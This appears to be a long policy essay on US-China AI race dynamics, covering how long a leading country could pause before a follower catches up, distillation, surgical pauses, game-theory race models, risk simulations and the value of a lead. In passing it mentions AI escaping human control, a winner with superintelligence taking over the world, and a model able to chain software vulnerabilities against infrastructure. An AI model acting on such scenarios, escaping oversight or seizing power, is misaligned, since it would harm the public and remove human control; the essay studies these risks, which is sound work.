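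American efforts to block distillation could push other companies the same way. Hindustan Times suggests that American laboratories may come to regret cutting off their rivals, since many Chinese researchers already doubt that relying on distillation is wise. If China could no longer copy American models, it would fall further behind at first. Over time, though, more of its progress would be its own, and an American slowdown would affect it less.

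People who want to slow down safely often argue both that China would slow down too, because it depends on American models, and that blocking distillation would widen the American lead and leave more time for safety work. But the more effective the blocking is, the weaker the first argument becomes, because China would already have lost most of the help that a slowdown was supposed to take away.

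## How long could a leader pause before being overtaken?

A country whose AI is six months ahead can probably pause for longer than six months before the follower catches up. The follower has been learning from the leader, and it slows down once there is little left to learn. *Catch-up time*, the number of months the follower would need to draw level if the leader stopped today, can therefore be much longer than the calendar lag.

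AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (August 2026) estimates that the US leads by about four to eight months but that China would take about a year to catch up. The forecasters attribute the difference to China's reliance on American models and algorithms. They don't show how they reached the one-year estimate.

Gan (2026), an economist at Texas A&M University, builds a mathematical model around these two judgements in *Agreements Have a Clock*. Readers can use it to calculate how dependent China would have to be on the United States for both to be true, and how much less time the United States would have if China were less dependent.

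### Why catching up takes longer than the lag

Gan's follower advances in two ways. Its own researchers move it forward at a speed *a*, and diffusion from the leader closes a fixed share, δ (delta), of the remaining gap each month. If G is the gap in capability, then:

follower's speed = a + δG

As long as both countries advance at the same speed, the gap stays at its starting size, G₀. The calendar lag is the gap divided by that speed, or G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀).

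When the leader stops, the gap starts to shrink at the follower's speed. The follower's own research removes the same amount every month, but diffusion removes less and less, because it closes a fixed share of a gap that keeps getting smaller. After t months the gap is:

G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ)e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower draws level when this reaches zero, which happens after:

T = ln(1 + u) ÷ δ, where u = δG₀ ÷ a

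Here ln is the natural logarithm, and u is the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the halt. Dividing T by the calendar lag leaves an expression that depends only on u:

T ÷ lag = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

As u approaches zero, this ratio approaches 1, so a follower that copies nothing closes a six-month lag in six months. The ratio rises with u and has no upper limit. It rises because the calendar lag is the time the follower would need at its present speed, and a follower that learns from the leader slows down after the leader stops.

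If the lag is six months and the catch-up time is 12 months, the ratio is 2, which requires u to be about 3.9. Diffusion then supplies u ÷ (1 + u), or about 80 per cent, of the follower's progress before the halt, and closes about 13 per cent of the gap each month.

In this example, the leader loses more than two-thirds of its lead in the first half of the pause. If the gap starts at six months' worth of progress, it falls to 3.5 after three months, 1.9 after six and 0.7 after nine. By the end, the follower is moving at a fifth of its original speed. A government watching the published scores might see the early losses and give up at the halfway point, when it could pause for another six months before being overtaken.

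The full version of the model adds growth in compute, which doubles every six months, and lets AI speed up AI research. It starts when the leader builds an *Automated Coder*, an AI that can do all the engineering work of machine learning, with the follower six months behind. Gan fits this version to the same lag and catch-up time and gets a similar result, with diffusion supplying 81 per cent of the follower's progress at the start.

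Gan inferred the 81 per cent from the AI Futures Project's two estimates rather than measuring it, so it is not evidence that China depends on the United States. Small changes in those estimates also alter the figure a great deal. If the catch-up time stays at 12 months, a lag of four months would mean that diffusion supplied 94 per cent of China's progress, and a lag of eight months would mean 58 per cent.

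### What if the follower relies on its own research?

Gan also works out what happens if the follower depends less on the leader. In the first four rows of the table below, the follower is six months behind and moving at the same initial speed, but more of that speed comes from its own work. In the last row, it has as much compute as the leader.

| Share of the follower's initial progress from diffusion | Speed of its own research relative to the leader's | Catch-up time |
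|---|---|---|
| 81% | 0.13 | 12.0 months |
| 61% | 0.27 | 9.1 months |
| 41% | 0.42 | 7.6 months |
| None | 0.71 | 6.0 months |
| None | 1.00 | 4.4 months |

The second column compares the two countries' research at the same date and the same level of capability. A follower with as much compute as the leader closes a six-month lag in 4.4 months. Compute keeps growing, so the follower has more chips now than the leader had when it made the same progress.

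The first row assumes a very weak follower. Gan assumes that research speed rises with the square root of compute, so four times the compute only doubles the speed. A follower researching at 0.13 of the leader's speed is therefore only as fast as the leader would be with 1.7 per cent of its compute. The Institute for Progress estimates that America has a 16-fold advantage in compute, which would give China about 6 per cent of the American total.

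With that 16-fold advantage, Gan's equations make China's own research a quarter as fast as America's and cut the catch-up time to about nine and a half months. With the ratio of five from national totals of high-end compute, it is about seven and a half months. These figures assume that compute is the only difference between the two countries' research. They suggest that a year is nearer the top of the plausible range than the middle.

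The institute's other estimate fits better with the AI Futures Project's catch-up time of a year. It implies that China would trail by about 13 months if it could not distil American models. If American development then stopped and China continued on the same path, China would catch up in about 13 months, or somewhat sooner if it could still copy existing models.

But the two approaches differ on what would happen next. By the institute's reasoning, China would overtake America without slowing down, because it would be moving at about the pace America had kept before the pause. In Gan's analysis, the follower has nobody left to copy once it catches up and must rely on its own slow research. In one of Gan's calculations, the leader pauses for three years, and the follower passes its frozen frontier after 12 months. The leader restarts at month 36 with all the compute it has accumulated and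 is still the first to build AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, at month 39.6.

Staying in a pause a month too long would therefore do the leader little harm if the follower is like Gan's, but considerable harm if it is like the institute's. Neither side has shown which follower China resembles, and the evidence on distillation in the previous section does not settle the question.

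A government can also try to lengthen the catch-up time. In Gan's full model, halving the rate of diffusion raises it from 12 months to 14.9, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter raises it to 13.5. In the table, less diffusion goes with a shorter catch-up time because the followers there have replaced the lost diffusion with their own research. Blocking distillation therefore gives the leader more time if China fails to replace what it has lost, but less time than before if China replaces it fully.

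### Slowing down instead of stopping

A leader that only slows down keeps adding to the gap. If it advances at a steady speed ν (nu), the gap changes each month by ν − a − δG, and it settles where these terms balance:

G* = (ν − a) ÷ δ

If the leader's rate of progress, ν, is at least as large as the follower's rate from its own research, a, the follower never catches up, because diffusion falls to zero as the gap closes. If ν is smaller than a, the follower eventually overtakes the leader, unless the leader finishes first.

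The blog essay *America First* speculates that an American slowdown might preserve the American lead if Chinese progress depends on American models. In Gan's model, this is true as long as ν is at least a. Below that threshold, dependence delays the overtaking but doesn't prevent it.

Even if it stays ahead, a leader that moves slower than the follower's original speed loses part of the gap and some of the catch-up time. The next table applies the formulas to the earlier example of a six-month lag and a 12-month catch-up time, and shows where the gap and catch-up time settle if the leader keeps to a slower speed.

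| Leader's speed | Gap, in months of full-speed progress | Calendar lag | Catch-up time if the leader then stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 6.0 | 6.0 months | 12.0 months |
| Three-quarters | 4.1 | 5.5 months | 9.8 months |
| Half | 2.2 | 4.5 months | 6.8 months |
| A quarter | 0.4 | 1.4 months | 1.6 months |

At half speed, the leader loses almost two-thirds of its lead, but the calendar lag falls only from 6.0 to 4.5 months. The lag shrinks less than the lead because a slower leader takes longer to cover the same distance. Published calendar lags would therefore understate how much of its lead America had lost by slowing down.

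Gan converts the threshold into a share of compute. At full speed, the leader uses half of its compute for capability research. Because research speed rises with the square root of compute, the leader slows to the speed of the follower's own research only when that share falls to 0.5 × 0.131², or about 0.86 per cent of its compute.

Below that share the leader can lose its lead, though even a little capability research delays this substantially. If the leader does none, the follower catches up after 12 months. If the leader spends 0.06 per cent of its compute on capability research, catching up takes about 13.6 months, and at 0.5 per cent it takes about 20. At 0.85 per cent the follower catches up in month 46.9, just as the leader finishes.

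A leader that stayed so close to the threshold would be barely ahead. In Gan's runs, a leader that uses 2.5 per cent of its compute for capability research keeps its lead throughout, but at one point the follower is only 2.9 months from catching up. At 5 per cent, the closest the follower gets is 4.5 months. A government that wanted time to notice a problem and speed up again would need to stay well above the threshold.

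The figure of 0.86 per cent is probably too low for the United States, because it assumes the same weak follower as the 12-month catch-up time. The threshold requires the leader to put about as much compute into capability research as the follower does, if both use it equally well. If China has a sixteenth of America's compute and puts half of it into research, the United States would have to put in a sixteenth of 50 per cent, or about 3 per cent, of its own. If China has a fifth of America's compute, the United States would have to put in 10 per cent.

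The threshold also depends on the square-root assumption. If research speed rose in direct proportion to compute, and Gan's follower were still 0.131 times as fast as the leader, the threshold would be about 6.5 per cent. Even the highest of these figures is far below the half that Gan's leader normally spends, so the leader could slow down a lot and still stay above the threshold, though it could not stop completely.

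The model also assumes that the follower's compute grows at a fixed rate whatever the leader does, although Gan acknowledges that pacing could change the incentive to invest. If Beijing responded to an American pause by giving its laboratories more support, China would catch up sooner. China might instead slow down too. The AI Futures Project hopes that China would follow an American slowdown because China also wants AI development to be safe.

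Gan's diffusion is also too gradual to represent theft, so the catch-up times above assume that the leader keeps its models secure throughout the pause.

### Pausing at the last moment

If a unilateral pause can last only about a year, the leader has to decide when to take it. In *Pause For Thought*, a 2023 Astral Codex Ten summary of a debate among people worried about AI, Scott Alexander described one answer, which he called the *surgical pause*. The leader keeps going until just before it can build dangerous AI, then stops for slightly less time than its rival needs to catch up.

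The pause comes late because researchers learn more about controlling AI from more advanced systems. It is short because a longer pause would let China catch up. In Alexander's example, the West is about to create dangerous AI and China is two years behind, so the West should pause for 1.9999 years.

The extra decimals are a joke about precision, and Alexander explains that a leader might not know how close the danger is or how large its lead is. Supporters of the idea recommend great caution about both.

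A leader that slightly misjudges when AI will become dangerous could miss its chance to pause. Progress speeds up as AI takes over more of the research. In Gan's scenario, the leader needs 18 months at full speed to get from an Automated Coder to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. The first half of that progress takes about 15 months and the second half takes about three. A leader that planned to pause at the halfway point but stopped three months late would already have AI that surpasses human scientists.

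Governments may well act late. The AI Futures Project warns that companies may already have passed more dangerous milestones by the time everyone agrees that they have reached the Automated Coder milestone.

Uncertainty about the lead can cause the leader to restart too late. Suppose the leader plans to pause for 11 months because it expects the follower to need 12 to catch up. If the follower relies on its own research for most of its progress, it could catch up after seven or eight months, and the leader would be behind when it restarted.

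The leader would not find out quickly whether its follower relied on diffusion or on its own research. Suppose two followers are both six months behind and moving at the same speed when the pause begins, but one gets 80 per cent of its progress from diffusion and the other copies nothing. If their own research continues at a constant speed, after three months the first still has 3.5 months' worth of progress to make up and the second has three. That half-month difference is much smaller than the disagreement among current estimates of China's lag. After six months, the second has caught up, while the first is still 1.9 months behind.

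A cautious leader would have to plan for the second follower and pause for less than six months instead of about a year. Good intelligence about how Chinese laboratories train their models might therefore do more to extend a safe pause than better measurements of the gap.

Nora Belrose, an opponent of pausing whom Alexander quotes, argued that political pressure to lift a pause would grow as other countries caught up. She thought it would then be hard to lift the pause gradually, and companies might rush ahead just when the most dangerous systems were within reach.

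Alexander notes that a single leading company could in theory carry out a surgical pause without any agreement, and that some companies had promised to. A company would have less time than a country, since its American competitors are closer behind than China is. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, Greenblatt (2025) describes one plan in which the leading company uses a lead of two to nine months for safety work, and another in which the US government secures one to three years. Only the low end of the government's range fits within the AI Futures Project's estimate of how long China would take to catch up. To get two or three years, the government would have to slow China down or make a deal with it.

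### Early or late?

The main argument for delaying a pause is that a month of safety work is more useful later. The AI Futures Project cares most about slowing down late in AI development, when moving too fast is most dangerous and more capable AI could help with alignment. Amodei objected to the 2023 pause proposal for much the same reason.

Alexander also lists two ways an early pause could do harm. The first is overhang, where chips keep improving while companies wait, so AI could jump forward when they start again. The second is that China could catch up, which he calls burning timeline in a race.

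The second objection seems too strong under Gan's equations, at least for a short pause well before the danger. A leader that restarts at full speed begins to pull away again. In the example with a six-month lag, a three-month pause cuts the gap from 6.0 to 3.5 months' worth of progress, but a year after the restart it is back to 5.5. The leader recovers because the follower never had the research capacity to keep up from close behind. If the follower instead moved at the same speed without copying, the leader would never regain the lost three months.

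Waiting to pause is also risky, because a government that plans to pause later may change its mind or lose power to a less cautious one. The AI Futures Project adds that starting early would set a precedent and let officials learn how to enforce a slowdown before much depended on it.

The follower may also become more self-reliant in the meantime. According to Astral Codex Ten, China expects to need about ten years to catch up with American chip production and accepts that its models will lag until then. If it succeeds, an American government that waits until the mid-2030s to pause will face a follower closer to the bottom of Gan's first table, with a catch-up time of perhaps six months. The catch-up time can also fall over a much shorter period, even with no change in China's policy. It drops from 12 months to 9.9 at its lowest when both of Gan's countries race at full speed.

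A leader's advantage also depends on its security. The AI Futures Project thinks American companies are far from being able to keep out a major state's intelligence service. If they race to superhuman AI without fixing this, China could steal it almost immediately, erasing the lead when it mattered most. Slowing down early while improving security could leave the United States with a larger lead at the dangerous stage than racing would. But a slowdown without better security would shrink the lead and leave the models as easy to steal as before.

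Members of the AI Futures Project disagree about whether to begin aggressive pacing now. Some think it would clearly be good, while others expect it to make little difference or help slightly. They disagree partly because their median forecasts for the Automated Coder milestone range from 2027 to 2030. They agree that aggressive pacing should start by the time that milestone is reached, and that a moderate trial should start immediately.

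Gan's search for the best starting date partly supports this. With an 18-month takeoff, a unilateral pause removes the most risk if it begins as soon as the leader has an Automated Coder. With a 36-month takeoff, the best start is 14.8 months later. The longest safe pause is about 12 months in both cases. But Gan assumes that a month of safety research adds the same amount of knowledge whether researchers study weak models or strong ones. This leaves out the main reason for waiting, so we can't use the model to judge whether that reason outweighs the others.

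Alexander has since backed a plan that would largely avoid the choice. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes the AI Futures Project's proposal for the United States and China to develop AI together under mutual inspection, then pause in the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts. AI at that level should be able to do much of the alignment research while people can still contain it. The pause would last years, far longer than the United States could stop alone without being overtaken.

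For a country acting alone, the best time to pause depends on how much of its lead it can regain afterward. If the follower advances mostly through diffusion of the leader's work, the leader can pause briefly early on to improve security and test its rules, recover most of the lost ground, and still have most of a year for a longer pause near the danger point. If the follower does most of its own research, each month of early pausing shortens the later pause by a month, and the two together may total only about six months.

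## How could a pause raise the long-run risk?

A pause would leave the world in more danger than a race only if the lost months caused something worse than a lost lead, such as a rushed launch or a reckless winner. Some of the ways this could happen require the follower to catch up, but others could occur even if the leader had no rival.

### Less time at the critical moment

A leader that is a year ahead can stop for months to test a dangerous model, but not if an earlier pause has already used up 11 months of its lead. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry as a simple game. Each team has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, builds the first powerful AI. That AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success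 at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. When *e* is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by D. To win, the second team has to cut its safety to just below s − D. Winning that way is worth about s − D to it, because that is now the chance of avoiding a disaster. Losing is worth s(1 − e). The second team stays out of the contest only if losing is worth at least as much as winning, so the most safety the leader can afford is:

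s = D ÷ e, up to a maximum of 1

With an enmity of 0.6 and a gap of 0.3, the leader's safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50 per cent. If a pause halves the gap, the chance of disaster rises to 75 per cent. But at the same enmity, a leader with a gap of at least 0.6 already takes every precaution, so a pause that keeps the gap at or above that level does not raise the chance of disaster.

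The game includes the downside of a pause but not the benefit. It treats safety only as a choice that slows a team down. The teams learn nothing as they play, so a year of research can't make later systems safer. The game can show why a narrow lead is dangerous, but not whether a pause is worth the lost lead.

Knowing how far along a rival is can also raise the risk. The table applies the paper's formulas to two races, each between two teams. Capabilities run from 0 to 3 in the first race and from 0 to 0.5 in the second. In both races, abandoning all safety adds 1 to a team's score.

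| Race | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows its own | Each team knows both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability matters a lot, enmity of 1 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| Capability matters little, enmity of 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when that capability is low. If capabilities vary widely, a weak team seldom wins, so disasters are rare. When both teams know each other's capabilities, the leader takes risks whenever its rival is close, even if both are highly capable. In the second race, the teams are much less hostile, and public knowledge of capabilities is safer because some leaders learn that they have room for caution.

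*Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to this game, so the better performer usually wins but not always. A race is more *decisive* if a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely. More decisive races are generally more dangerous, because cutting corners raises the chance of winning by more. Public knowledge of capabilities is riskier than private knowledge only when decisiveness is high. In the paper's main example, the threshold is a decisiveness of 6, at which a performance lead of 0.1 gives about a 65 per cent chance of winning.

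If AI that improves itself can turn a few weeks' lead into a permanent one, a close follower puts the leader under great pressure to rush. But the leader has less reason to rush if the next advance depends largely on luck, or if whoever comes second can soon copy it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also consider races in which both the winner's and the loser's systems can cause a disaster. Both sides then spend less on safety, since each gets only part of the benefit of its own caution. This version fits AI better than the simpler game, because two countries could run dangerous systems at the same time.

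### When a close race is safer

In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022) find that a rival can become less dangerous by catching up. In their model, two states learn about a risky technology over time. In each period, a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it can build, or deploy a weaker version it understands better. A state that masters the technology completely can use it without risk. A disaster is worse for both states than losing the race.

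A lagging country waits to deploy if it has little fear of losing, or if its inferior technology gives it little chance of winning. The danger rises if it catches up, because both countries then start to deploy. But a lagging country that is desperate and has a real chance of winning gambles on technology it barely understands. Catching up reduces the danger from such a country, because it can get the same performance from a version it understands better.

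An American pause could therefore raise or lower the risk, depending on how far behind China is. If China were holding back because it was too far behind to win, a pause could bring it close enough to gamble. If China were already gambling, letting it catch up could make it more careful. The paper warns against reading this as advice to widen or narrow gaps, and suggests that reducing hostility may work better. In the model, greater hostility never lowers the risk.

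Stafford and colleagues also show how safety research can backfire. In one example, where enmity between two states is fairly low, both always deploy their most powerful version if its chance of causing a disaster is below about 17 per cent. Above about 20 per cent, they hold back or choose a weaker version. A safety advance that cut the chance from 21 to 16 per cent could therefore raise the total risk, because both states would then deploy their most powerful version. A pause might have this effect if it ended with a half-finished safety method, but it would not if it produced a large improvement.

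### Safety rules that raise the global risk

Gan simulates an American slowdown during which the follower keeps racing. In this simulation, unlike in the race games, safety research builds up knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. The follower learns about safety at half the leader's normal rate. The table gives the chance that either country causes a catastrophe, first assuming that all danger ends once one of them reaches AI that surpasses human scientists in every field, then assuming that some danger remains.

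| Leader's policy | Global risk if the first arrival ends the danger | Part of that risk from the follower | Global risk if the danger continues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 13 points | 99% |
| Monthly ceiling on risk | 97% | 47 points | 99% |
| Delay before new models help with research | 87% | 36 points | 97% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute going to customers | 71% | 18 points | 96% |
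| More safety research, no slowdown | 57% | 16 points | 99% |
| Steady slowdown with more safety research | 41% | 31 points | 86% |
| 12-month pause, with the freed compute going to safety research | 29% | 10 points | 94% |

Without a follower, the leader's own risk would fall from 75 per cent to 65 per cent under the risk ceiling, or to 68 per cent under the delay. With a racing follower, both policies raise the global risk because they slow the leader at the worst time.

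In Gan's scenario, three-quarters of the risk the leader would face at full speed falls in the second half of the capability range, which takes only the last three months of an 18-month takeoff. A ceiling on monthly risk slows the leader most in that half, so it spends longer with its most dangerous systems. Meanwhile the follower reaches the same level with less safety knowledge, and two highly dangerous programmes then run at once.

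The 12-month pause comes at the start of the takeoff, when the leader's models are much less dangerous than they later become and the follower's are weaker still. By Gan's formula, moving all research compute into safety makes the leader learn about safety 2.2 times as fast, and it keeps that knowledge for the dangerous stage. If the leader gives the freed compute to customers instead, the global risk is 71 per cent rather than 29, so most of the benefit comes from the safety work. Even without a pause, moving compute from customers to safety cuts the risk to 57 per cent and doesn't reduce the leader's lead.

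The warning about ceilings and delays assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes, which Gan suggests could happen through some defensive intervention by the winner. Slowing the leader then does harm partly because it postpones that intervention. If the danger continues until both countries finish, the ceiling leaves the risk at 99 per cent and the delay lowers it slightly, so neither backfires. But the pause also helps much less, leaving a risk of 94 per cent, or 62 per cent if the follower's safety research is as productive as the leader's normally is. If the follower keeps its slower programme but adopts half of the leader's progress on safety, the risk is 47 per cent. A leader that can't count on ending the danger by finishing first would therefore gain a lot by sharing its safety research.

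These figures describe a scenario, and its central estimate of 75 per cent is a judgement by the AI Futures Project. With a takeoff of 36 months instead of 18, a well-timed pause lowers the global risk only from 87 per cent to 49 per cent. Amodei's proposal that companies wait before using a new model in research resembles Gan's delay. The simulation doesn't show that Amodei's rule would backfire, but it is a reason to check how much the rule would slow the leader at the most dangerous stage.

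### Would a Chinese lead be worse than an American one?

A pause could also do harm by letting a less careful developer reach advanced AI first. Game-theory models of the AI race don't show which country that would be. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, any team in the same position with the same knowledge would be equally cautious. Gan assumes that the follower learns less about safety. The claim that China would be more dangerous in the lead therefore needs separate evidence.

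One argument that a pause could raise the long-run risk concerns what a government would do with AI that worked as intended. Emery-Xu and colleagues note that AI has already increased domestic surveillance in authoritarian countries. More capable systems could do much of the surveillance and policing that now requires people, who can refuse orders. Chinese citizens can't vote their government out, so a party that used AI to entrench itself might never lose power. This kind of fear is why Amodei insists that authoritarian states must not be the first to build powerful AI.

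Another argument is that closed political systems handle bad news poorly. An official who reports a problem with a prestigious project may be blamed for it, and an engineer who warns the public may go to prison. At Chernobyl, Soviet secrecy about known reactor faults contributed to the disaster. A Chinese laboratory might conceal signs that it was losing control of a model until it was too late to act.

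But the Chinese Communist Party tolerates no rival source of power, so it also has a strong reason to fear AI that it can't control. The Chinese state is already closely involved with the country's AI companies and could stop them quickly. During 2026 it turned away Nvidia's H200 chips after Washington allowed their sale, which suggests that it put its own chip industry ahead of short-term AI progress. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) concludes that China does not yet appear bent on racing to superintelligence.

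This evidence has another explanation, since a government that expected a long race might refuse foreign chips because it wanted to win. China has also never held the lead, so its conduct as a follower may not show how it would behave as the leader. In the United States, Trump has rejected AI guardrails, and an American lead would give great power to whoever held office at the time. Elections and courts might limit how that person used it, but very powerful AI would make it easier for a government to escape those limits.

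Much of the disagreement comes from people fearing different disasters. If the main danger is that AI escapes human control, which country develops it matters only to the extent that one is more careful than another. The country's political system matters far more if the main danger is a government using obedient AI to dominate others. Someone could reasonably believe that China would be more likely to stop a dangerous project and also more likely to abuse a successful one.

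People also disagree about how long a winner's advantage would last. Rendall and colleagues report the view that the first country with superintelligence could take over the world. They also cite the political scientist James Fearon, who thinks countermeasures could protect a nuclear deterrent even against superintelligence, and others who expect espionage to make any advantage brief. If Fearon or these others are right, the United States could recover from a year of Chinese leadership.

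### Overhang and an abrupt restart

A pause could cause some harms even if the leading country kept its lead. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could go wrong. Only three are mainly about rival countries: work continues in less cooperative states, the campaign draws governments' attention to AI's strategic importance, and parties to an agreement cheat or accuse each other of cheating. Bostrom judges timing by the interests of people alive today, and often favours moving quickly to advanced AI and then pausing briefly before full deployment. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls this accelerationism and finds it abhorrent. The list doesn't depend on Bostrom's view of timing, but he doesn't give probabilities for the items on it.

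One risk is *overhang*, a jump in progress after a pause, which Scott Alexander also warned about. Extra chips and better algorithms would both make the jump larger, and people would have had no chance to get used to intermediate systems. In Bostrom's extreme case, the pause lasts until dangerous AI can run on consumer hardware, and no government can control it.

Under Gan's equations, the 18-month takeoff shrinks to about 11 months after a 12-month pause and to less than four months after a three-year pause, because compute keeps growing while the leader waits.

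Gan nevertheless finds that the pause lowers the risk, partly because of how the model treats speed. In the model, each step up in capability is equally dangerous whether it takes a week or a year, except that a faster developer has less time to learn about safety along the way. The model leaves out the time that governments, companies and other institutions need to adapt. If that time is what keeps people safe, a fast restart would be more dangerous than Gan estimates.

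Supporters of a pause reply that a good one would also limit chips and algorithms, and would end gradually. Without such limits, demand for chips might stay high. In an interview summarised by Tom Reed, the guest describes a "product overhang": people could spend years learning to use existing models better, even if companies trained no new ones. That would reduce the economic cost of a pause, but revenue from those models could also pay for more data centres.

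Overhang also helps protect a country that pauses alone from falling behind permanently. Gan's leader can win after a three-year pause only because its stock of chips has kept growing. If it froze that stock to make the restart safer, it would give up its best means of regaining the lead.

### Work that moves out of reach

A pause might also change who develops AI and where. Companies could move the work to countries with looser rules or continue it secretly. Bostrom considers a pause that exempts national security, which would push development from civilian laboratories into military ones. He fears this would bring more emphasis on destructive uses, less democratic oversight, a greater risk of AI-assisted coups and perhaps less competent work on alignment.

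The largest projects would be hard to move abroad, at least for now, because frontier training needs huge data centres that take years to build and use a lot of electricity. A government that restricted both training at home and chip exports could block most of the obvious ways to move. Smaller experiments and algorithm research are much easier to move, so the risk of work shifting abroad grows if a pause lasts long enough for dangerous AI to need less compute.

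The military exemption is more plausible, because governments rarely want to bind their own armed forces while a rival continues. A law could cover state laboratories on the same terms as companies, but outsiders would find it hard to check whether the laboratories complied. A poorly drafted pause could put the most capable systems where independent safety researchers have the least access, even if China gained nothing.

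### Spending political support too early

If a government pauses before the danger is visible, the public sees lost jobs and delayed products but not any disaster the pause prevented. People may conclude that the pause was pointless and refuse to support another when it would matter more. Bostrom adds that calls for a pause could have the same effect even if governments ignore them, because those who gave the warning lose credibility if no catastrophe follows.

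Bostrom thinks the campaign for a pause could also do damage. It might produce rules that add paperwork without reducing serious risks, drive some activists to violence, or provoke AI companies into uniting against safety researchers. If the pause goes ahead, it could cause a recession, require intrusive enforcement, or become a permanent ban. It would also extend the period in which people face the dangers of existing AI without help from better systems. He allows that a failed campaign could do some good, for example by attracting money to safety research.

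Supporters answer that many of these objections apply only to a failed or badly designed pause. That is a fair reply to someone who opposes every pause, but governments have to choose between policies they could carry out. A law's expected effect includes the chance that it will be weakened or that work will continue elsewhere.

The objection about timing was stronger in 2023 than it is now, because advocates can now point to an actual incident, the attack on Hugging Face. The public could also judge a short pause by whether it completed a definite task, such as securing model weights. An open-ended pause justified only by a future danger would be more likely to use up public support.

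### Racing from behind

If the United States pauses for too long, it may restart in second place. Its government would probably be under intense pressure to catch up, and might drop the safety rules it had paused to develop. The country would then be the dangerous laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. It would still have excellent researchers and more chips than anyone else, so it would have a real chance of winning by taking risks.

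A country may react this way even if it only believes it is behind. Emery-Xu and colleagues give the missile gap as an example. In the late 1950s, the US Air Force estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead in intercontinental missiles, and the United States began a rapid build-up. By 1961, when the US government learned of the mistake, the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had four. The build-up continued, and by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. Misleading AI rankings could cause a similar panic during a pause, even if the United States was still ahead.

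Fear of falling behind can also make war more likely, and a pause that goes on too long could make the United States desperate. Rendall and colleagues warn that automated nuclear decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, and that uncertainty about the balance of power could lead both sides to expect victory. But refusing to pause could also make China desperate. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, Ord argues that if the United States came close to neutralising China's nuclear deterrent, China would have a strong incentive to strike first.

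The simplest protection is to restart development early, but a government would then have to end a popular safety measure based on uncertain intelligence about another country.

### If China moved ahead alone

If China overtook a paused United States, it might be under less pressure than either country is today. In Armstrong and colleagues' game, how much care the leader takes depends on its lead over the next competitor. If America stopped for good, China's nearest active competitor would be far behind, so China could take great care. It might even slow down, especially if it shared the fears that had led America to stop.

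China would have this slack only if it believed America would stay paused. A published end date would give China a deadline, and a growing stock of American chips would make the restart look more threatening. Both measures would protect America from losing the race permanently, but they would also give China a reason to hurry.

The whole field might also slow down. Suppose the leader in Gan's model stops for good at the Automated Coder milestone. Once the follower has caught up, it has nobody to copy. By Gan's equations, it would reach AI that surpasses human scientists in about month 48, 30 months later than a leader that never paused. A follower that relied entirely on its own research would get there in month 24, so the leader's stopping would delay dangerous AI by only six months.

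Even the longer delay might not make the world much safer. In the run of Gan's model where the leader only just stays ahead, the global risk with ordinary spending on safety is 72 per cent, compared with 80 per cent in a full-speed race. Progress is much slower, but people live with dangerous systems for more months, and the follower's programme accounts for 59 of the 72 percentage points.

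## Does a larger lead make restraint easier?

A country with a larger lead can pause for longer before being overtaken, so many people who want the United States to slow down also want it to pull further ahead of China first. This plan works only if policy can add enough to the lead and China doesn't try harder in response to falling behind.

### What is a lead worth?

On one view, the country with the best AI will decide the balance of power, or as Trump put it, "Whoever wins AI, wins." Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper that describes two scenarios for that year, argues that an army could field a new AI capability within weeks. Advanced models could also speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would spread to other technologies. The paper's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them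 without human help. If a Chinese laboratory had built such a model first, Beijing could have used it to break into American infrastructure.

The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) reply in *The AI Race Isn't Real* that the space race ended when someone landed on the Moon, but AI competition has no such finish line. New weapons have always spread to other countries able to build them, and software spreads faster. A country could make its win permanent only by conquering its rival, destroying the rival's ability to do AI research, or threatening it with annihilation. Anthropic also rejects the idea of a finish line and describes a continuing contest. The disagreement between the two sides is about how long an advantage lasts and how much a country can do with it.

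Arbel and Tokson think a lead in AI lasts only briefly, because knowledge about AI leaks out. OpenAI said little about how it built o1, its first reasoning model, but the release in September 2024 proved that the approach worked. DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson accept that self-improving AI could give the leader a durable advantage if progress became exponential, but they expect diminishing returns.

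They also name two technologies in which leads have lasted for decades: stealth aircraft and extreme ultraviolet lithography, which chipmakers use to print the smallest circuits. Both depend on factories, huge investment and know-how that nobody can copy from a paper. Lithography matters a great deal here because the most advanced AI chips are made with it.

Parrack (2026) argues in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* that the main American advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, and that a few months of extra research matter less. More compute lets a country run more AI researchers and experiments. As AI improves, the country can also run more AI workers across the economy and, if necessary, in the military. If he is right, a pause in research gives up a research lead that leaks anyway but keeps the compute lead, provided that the leader goes on building data centres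 and export controls hold.

Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks how a marginal advantage in a frontier model would lead to military domination, and why manufacturing, energy, alliances and logistics should suddenly matter so little. A short lead is easiest to exploit in hacking, where an attacker needs no new factories or equipment. In most other fields, a country would need longer than six months to turn a better model into stronger military forces.

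### The commitment problem

The leader can safely give up some of its lead if the lead is worth little, but if the lead is decisive, the leader may not be able to slow down even in return for a promise from its rival.

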